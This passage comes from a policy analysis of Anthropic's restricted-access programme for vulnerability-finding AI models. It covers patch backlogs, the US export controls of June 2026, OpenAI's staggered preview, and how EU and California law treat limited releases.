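During the head start, the first 50 or so partners found more than 10,000 flaws by late May that they rated high or critical. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, found 400 of those. By October, Anthropic had counted at least 129,000 verified flaws of all kinds found between April and July. That total came from a survey of only some partners, so Anthropic expected the true impact to be at least five times higher.

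Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone repairs it and users install the repair. In May, Anthropic reported that maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious open-source flaws it had told them about, or 14%. It reasonably explained that the number was low because maintainers were still early in the 90 days they usually get before a flaw becomes public, and because some repairs appear without any announcement. But it also admitted that it was adding to the load on an overworked community, and that some maintainers had asked it to slow down.

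In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) welcomed the discoveries but found something "fishy" about the data. He thought it was a big problem that Anthropic was asking for trust instead of releasing details. Anthropic would reply that details of an unrepaired flaw help attackers, which is a good reason to withhold each flaw's details for a few months. But totals of how many flaws each group of partners has repaired would give an attacker very little.

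The later numbers look worse. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) analysed the public register in which Anthropic tracks its findings. On 2 November the register listed 37,966 findings, most without public entries. Anthropic had reported about 5,100 of the public ones to maintainers, who had fixed 217, or roughly 4%. Only 15 of those fixes had been added since early September, a pace at which fixing the rest would take more than 50 years.

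VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity called this a "staggering failure", but the register isn't a fair measure of Glasswing as a whole. It appears to cover only the open-source code that Anthropic scanned, not partners' repairs to their own products. Mozilla alone fixed more flaws in one version of Firefox than are marked as fixed in the whole register. The register is probably also out of date, because Garrity had traced 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic, twice the number marked as fixed. Nearly 5,000 of the reports went to maintainers unverified because those maintainers had asked for everything in bulk.

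Even so, open-source repairs are backlogged. On 8 October, Anthropic said its staff had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws. It then introduced a scanner that lets maintainers request a scan and check the results themselves, which moves the bottleneck from Anthropic's staff to the maintainers.

Garrity also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published flaws. He took this as a sign that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. It could equally mean that defenders repaired the flaws in time, which was the purpose of the head start.

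The number of findings marked as duplicates, which rose from two to more than 1,600 between September and November, may be a better guide to how long the head start lasted. Garrity's explanation is that the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to find the flaw and fix it first. If even half of the duplicates arose that way, other people had already found about 11% of the public findings. That would be much faster than the 5.7% a year that RAND estimated in 2017 for government stockpiles. However, some of the duplicates may be flaws that Anthropic recorded twice, and the people who found flaws first may not have needed a model like Mythos.

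### When a delay helps defenders

The value of a delay depends on how many flaws defenders can repair before attackers catch up. Suppose that a new model can find 1,000 dangerous flaws in widely used software, and that attackers will have an equally good model in eight months. If the partners repair 100 flaws a month, 200 will remain by then, but if they repair only 10 a month, 920 will remain.

After the eighth month, the developer gains nothing by continuing to restrict the model, since attackers already have an equally capable one. But if defenders outside the programme could have used the model to repair another 50 flaws a month, each further month of restriction leaves those 50 flaws unrepaired.

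Glasswing's first two months look worthwhile by this standard. Mythos Preview was well ahead of other models at writing exploits, companies such as Mozilla could repair their own code quickly, and Anthropic used the time to build safeguards. By the autumn, restricting the ability to find flaws was harder to justify, because small models could find some of the same flaws and maintainers had more reports than they could handle.

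Those maintainers need staff and money for repairs more than they need a stronger model. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning product, companies used Opus 4.7, a public model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in their own code. That is almost ten times as many as the open-source register recorded in seven months. Anthropic attributed the difference mostly to companies being able to repair their own code at once, while open-source repairs usually have to wait for volunteers. To make good use of a partner-only period, a developer should therefore choose partners partly by how fast they can make repairs, and pay for repairs where nobody else will.

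Anthropic committed itself to another delay on 30 November. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would pause general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the pause was meant to let safety and security measures keep up with development. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Amodei presented the essay as a sequel to one from September that had called for a slowdown in AI development.

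The condition for ending the pause is the same one Anthropic set in April, and it is better than requiring a fixed number of incident-free months with partners. Amodei argues in the essay that the danger of misuse depends on what safeguards developers put in place and how they test them. A pause gives Anthropic time to put safeguards in place and test them.

A partner-only period can't stop other companies from releasing equally capable models. If one of them does so with weak safeguards before Anthropic's filters are ready, attackers will use that model, and the restriction will mostly keep Anthropic's model from honest people. A partner-only period is therefore most justified for abilities that no one else is close to matching, and Anthropic would need to keep testing rival and open-weight models to know which those are.

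## How governments shape the list of trusted users

Anthropic picked the first Glasswing partners itself, but in June 2026 the US government took over part of that choice. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary scheme for new frontier models. Developers could show a model to the government up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early access. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) cited reports that lobbying had cut the period from 90 days. On 12 June, the administration used a compulsory power instead of the voluntary scheme.

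### The export controls of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a few Glasswing partners on 9 June. The government had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved its release, according to a person close to the company quoted in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it now needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The rule applied worldwide, including to Anthropic's foreign staff in the United States. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reported that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties.

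Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so that evening it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, even though the order was about foreigners.

Some partners kept access to Mythos Preview, the April model. The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* reported that Cisco and the industrial security firm Dragos still had it, but that ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had lost the place in Glasswing that Anthropic had offered it. Anthropic did not explain how it chose which partners kept access.

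On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter allowing Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and government agencies, according to *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026). The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the exemption also covered foreign employees of these organisations and of Anthropic. For the next few days, selected US organisations could use Mythos 5, which has no cyber classifiers, but nobody could use Fable 5, the version with them.

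Restoring the partners' version first makes sense only if officials thought vetting gave better protection than safeguards. In the worked example, it does if the public safeguards stop 99% of attempts and the developer cuts off leaks within two days. The public version then leads to one successful attack a year, compared with about 0.4 for the partners' version. But if the safeguards stop 99.9% of attempts, the public version leads to only 0.1 successful attacks a year, which would mean the government restored the riskier version first.

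Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and work with it on protocols for future models, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Lutnick reserved the right to bring the controls back.

### The legal basis and the missing explanations

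Lutnick had used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs an export licence. The Commerce Department has regularly sent such letters to firms that sell chip technology to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* called the breadth of this one unprecedented.

The letter cited two legal powers. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the department can set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. It can also require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The government gave that risk as its main reason.

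Both powers fit the case badly. Anthropic's users access the model remotely and never receive it. As Mayer Brown points out, the department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that such access is not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to give the department authority over it. The rules on military intelligence list particular countries, but the order treated Canadians and Russians the same. A Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority.

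The government has not published the evidence behind the order. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, the one Amazon's researchers had found. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). He would not confirm or deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. He also said other departments had not reviewed the order and did not have to.

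Kessler referred questions about the evaluation to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to Anthropic, the centre's researchers later judged even the original safeguards extremely strong, so it is hard to see what they could have found to justify the order.

Officials also haven't explained why they blocked a model three days after reportedly approving it, why they acted only against Anthropic when other companies' models could find the same flaws, or how they chose the 100 or so organisations. Wingrove and Metz (2026) noted in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that it was unclear what Anthropic had done to satisfy officials. Anthropic's new classifier is very unlikely to be why they restored Mythos 5, because it protected a different model, Fable 5.

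Some people suspected that the government was retaliating against Anthropic for its dispute with the Pentagon. The government's treatment of OpenAI is modest evidence against this, since OpenAI had to limit a release even though it had reached an agreement with the Pentagon.

### OpenAI's limited preview

On the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 Sol and two smaller models, Terra and Luna, to a small group of customers. It said that the government had asked for this limited preview and that it planned to make the models generally available within weeks. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that officials received the customers' names from OpenAI and responded with feedback. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* reported that the administration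 approved customers case by case and that its criteria were unclear.

OpenAI had judged Sol below its "critical" level of cyber danger. In tests on Firefox and Chrome, the model found the beginnings of an exploit but did not produce a working one. The government was therefore vetting the users of a model that OpenAI considered nearly ready for the public.

OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary and did not want it to become the long-term default. But OpenAI had just watched the government shut down its main rival's best models, and it might not have felt free to refuse. Kessler later told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the process in the executive order.

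### Which countries have access now

Before the export controls, Anthropic was adding foreign partners quickly. Capital Brief's *Anthropic expands Mythos to 200 organisations, Australia among new partners*, citing the Financial Times, reported that the June expansion included organisations in Australia, Canada, India, Japan, South Korea and much of western Europe. After the controls ended, Anthropic still had to coordinate with the government before restoring Mythos 5 to partners abroad.

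Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reported that ENISA got Mythos 5 in September, three months late. By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 to selected US organisations, and Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI* (2026) noted that ENISA still could not access the newer version. The UK's testers also had to wait for Mythos 5.1.

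Foreign organisations can now apply for Mythos 5.2 through the Cyber Verification Program. The programme's published rules contain no list of eligible countries and no nationality test, although Anthropic does not offer its services in China or Russia. On 30 November, Anthropic also opened the model to verified US public-sector security teams through a section of Amazon's cloud built for government work (Anthropic, *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden*, 2026). OpenAI excludes some regions from Daybreak, its trusted-access programme for security work, and decides applications from elsewhere individually, so living in an eligible country does not guarantee access to its cyber models.

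*Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (Claims Journal, 2026) reported that the US government still helps vet applicants for Specialized Access, Anthropic's top tier. To get this access, a German team that tests Germany's power grid would therefore have to pass a review involving a foreign government and explain which attacks it wants to carry out that the lower tiers forbid. Anthropic's rules don't specify what the government checks or whether it can veto an applicant.

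### Nationality compared with conduct and security

The known leaks give mixed evidence on whether restricting access by nationality prevents leaks. The June order might have excluded Peter Williams, an Australian who sold a US contractor's exploits to a Russian broker. It would not have excluded the American security professionals who took part in ransomware attacks. The North Korean worker at KnowBe4 used a real American's identity, so a document check would have shown that he was American. Storm-2139 used keys stolen from customers, whose nationality made no difference.

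A country's laws can matter more than a person's nationality. Even an honest Chinese company must obey its government's rule to report software flaws within 48 hours. Microsoft responded by giving less information to firms in countries with such rules, which targets that specific leak route. The June order instead applied to people from every country, including those whose governments cannot require such reports.

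Suppose a partner has 7,000 American employees and 3,000 foreign ones, and that 1 in 10,000 Americans and 3 in 10,000 foreigners would leak access in a year. The expected number of leakers is then 0.7 Americans and 0.9 foreigners. Excluding all the foreigners removes 56% of the risk, but the Americans can still leak, and 30% of the staff lose access even though nearly all of them are honest. If both groups are equally likely to leak, the exclusion removes only 30% of the risk.

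Security requirements can reduce harm as much as nationality restrictions, without excluding anyone. In the worked example, short-lived keys cut the harm from stolen logins by about three quarters. Monitoring and two-person approval work against dishonest employees as well as stolen logins, and they apply to staff of any nationality.

Governments have reasons to consider nationality. A foreign state can threaten an employee's relatives who live there, and prosecutors may never be able to try someone who leaks from abroad. These risks justify closer checks on some applicants, but they are weak grounds for a worldwide ban. The government itself dropped the nationality test for trusted organisations' employees after two weeks.

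### Whether a limited release escapes the law

In the European Union and California, offering a model only to vetted users mostly doesn't exempt a developer from the legal duties of a public launch.

The EU's AI Act applies once a developer places a general-purpose model on the EU market. Placing a model on the market means supplying it there for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. The Act sets no minimum number of customers. It very probably applied when Anthropic gave Mythos to companies in France and Germany.

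Developers of the most powerful models must also test them, reduce systemic risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, however few people use it. The number of users matters mainly when the European Commission considers adding a model below that threshold, because reach is one of the factors it weighs. The Act presumes a high impact on the market at 10,000 registered business users in the EU, far more than Glasswing ever had.

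The accompanying Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, lists limiting access to vetted users as an example of a safety measure. A developer can therefore use a limited release to help meet its duty to reduce risk, but it must still report to the EU's AI Office on the model and its dangers.

These duties leave a larger gap for models restricted by location than for models restricted to vetted users. A model supplied only in the United States isn't on the EU market, so Mythos Preview probably fell outside the duties at its launch. The gap may not have exempted Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic offered Europeans Fable 5.1, which has the same weights.

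California's SB 53 requires developers to publish a report on a new frontier model when they deploy it. A developer deploys a model by making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, so giving access to a single partner can trigger the requirement. The law exempts access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also treats making a model available to third parties as deployment.

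| Who gets the model | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Vetted customers in the EU and US | Applies | Counts as deployment |
| Vetted customers in the US only | Probably doesn't apply, unless the same model is on sale in the EU | Counts as deployment |
| Outside testers, before any release | Mostly exempt as testing | Exempt if evaluation is the main purpose |

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 preview shows how the categories can overlap. OpenAI was still testing the model, but customers were paying to use it for their own work, so the preview probably counted as deployment. SB 53 covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so a developer that trains a dangerous model with fewer operations can stay outside the law whether it releases the model to ten customers or to everyone.

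These laws regulate what a developer must do before and after it supplies a model, but they let the developer choose its trusted users. In the United States, the federal government has influenced that choice through private letters and requests.

### Who controls the list

Restricted lists give power and commercial advantage to a few companies and one state. Payment Expert (2026) reports that in May, European banks spent weeks asking for Mythos Preview so they could find weaknesses in their systems, until the US government intervened on national security grounds. JPMorganChase had been on the list since April, so the European banks had to compete with it while defending similar systems without the model.

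During the June shutdown, the government decided that foreigners could not use the newest models, and Anthropic decided who kept the older one. The Next Web argued that this gave one company a lot of discretion over a tool that matters to national security. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, described the government's role as an "informal" licensing regime with no consistent rules. Roytburg and Nolan reported that critics feared that, without published criteria or a way to appeal, officials could decide which companies reach the market and leave the others with no legal recourse.

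Some European lawmakers called the US government's power to shut off access a "kill switch". Chatham House warned that a "trusted partners" scheme discussed at the G7 summit would increase fears of a security gap between countries with access and those without. It also cited reports that Anthropic's engineers help the US National Security Agency use Mythos in operations against adversaries. A government that breaks into foreign networks benefits when flaws in those networks go unfixed, so it has a conflict of interest when it reviews foreign defenders for access.

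The main reply is that open access would help attackers before it helps defenders. Anthropic argued in June that Mythos 5's abilities made it "uniquely attractive to malicious actors". An attacker can use a flaw immediately, but a repair protects users only after they install it. Suppose attackers need 10 days with a new model to build a working exploit, and defenders need 70 days to get a repair installed. If everyone gets the model on the same day, users are exposed for 60 days. Giving defenders the model 60 days early would remove that exposure, unless attackers get an equivalent model during that time.

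This is a good argument for having a list, but a poor one for limiting it to one country's companies. If a German maker of hospital software is left off, its customers face the full 60 days of exposure when the model becomes widely available. The critics object mostly to how the list is made, and a government could answer much of their complaint by publishing its criteria, applying them to every developer, and giving rejected applicants reasons and a chance to appeal.

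Anthropic made a similar request in June. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. Its own October programme is partly transparent. Anthropic publishes detailed requirements for the two lower tiers, but much less about how it and the government choose members of the top tier.
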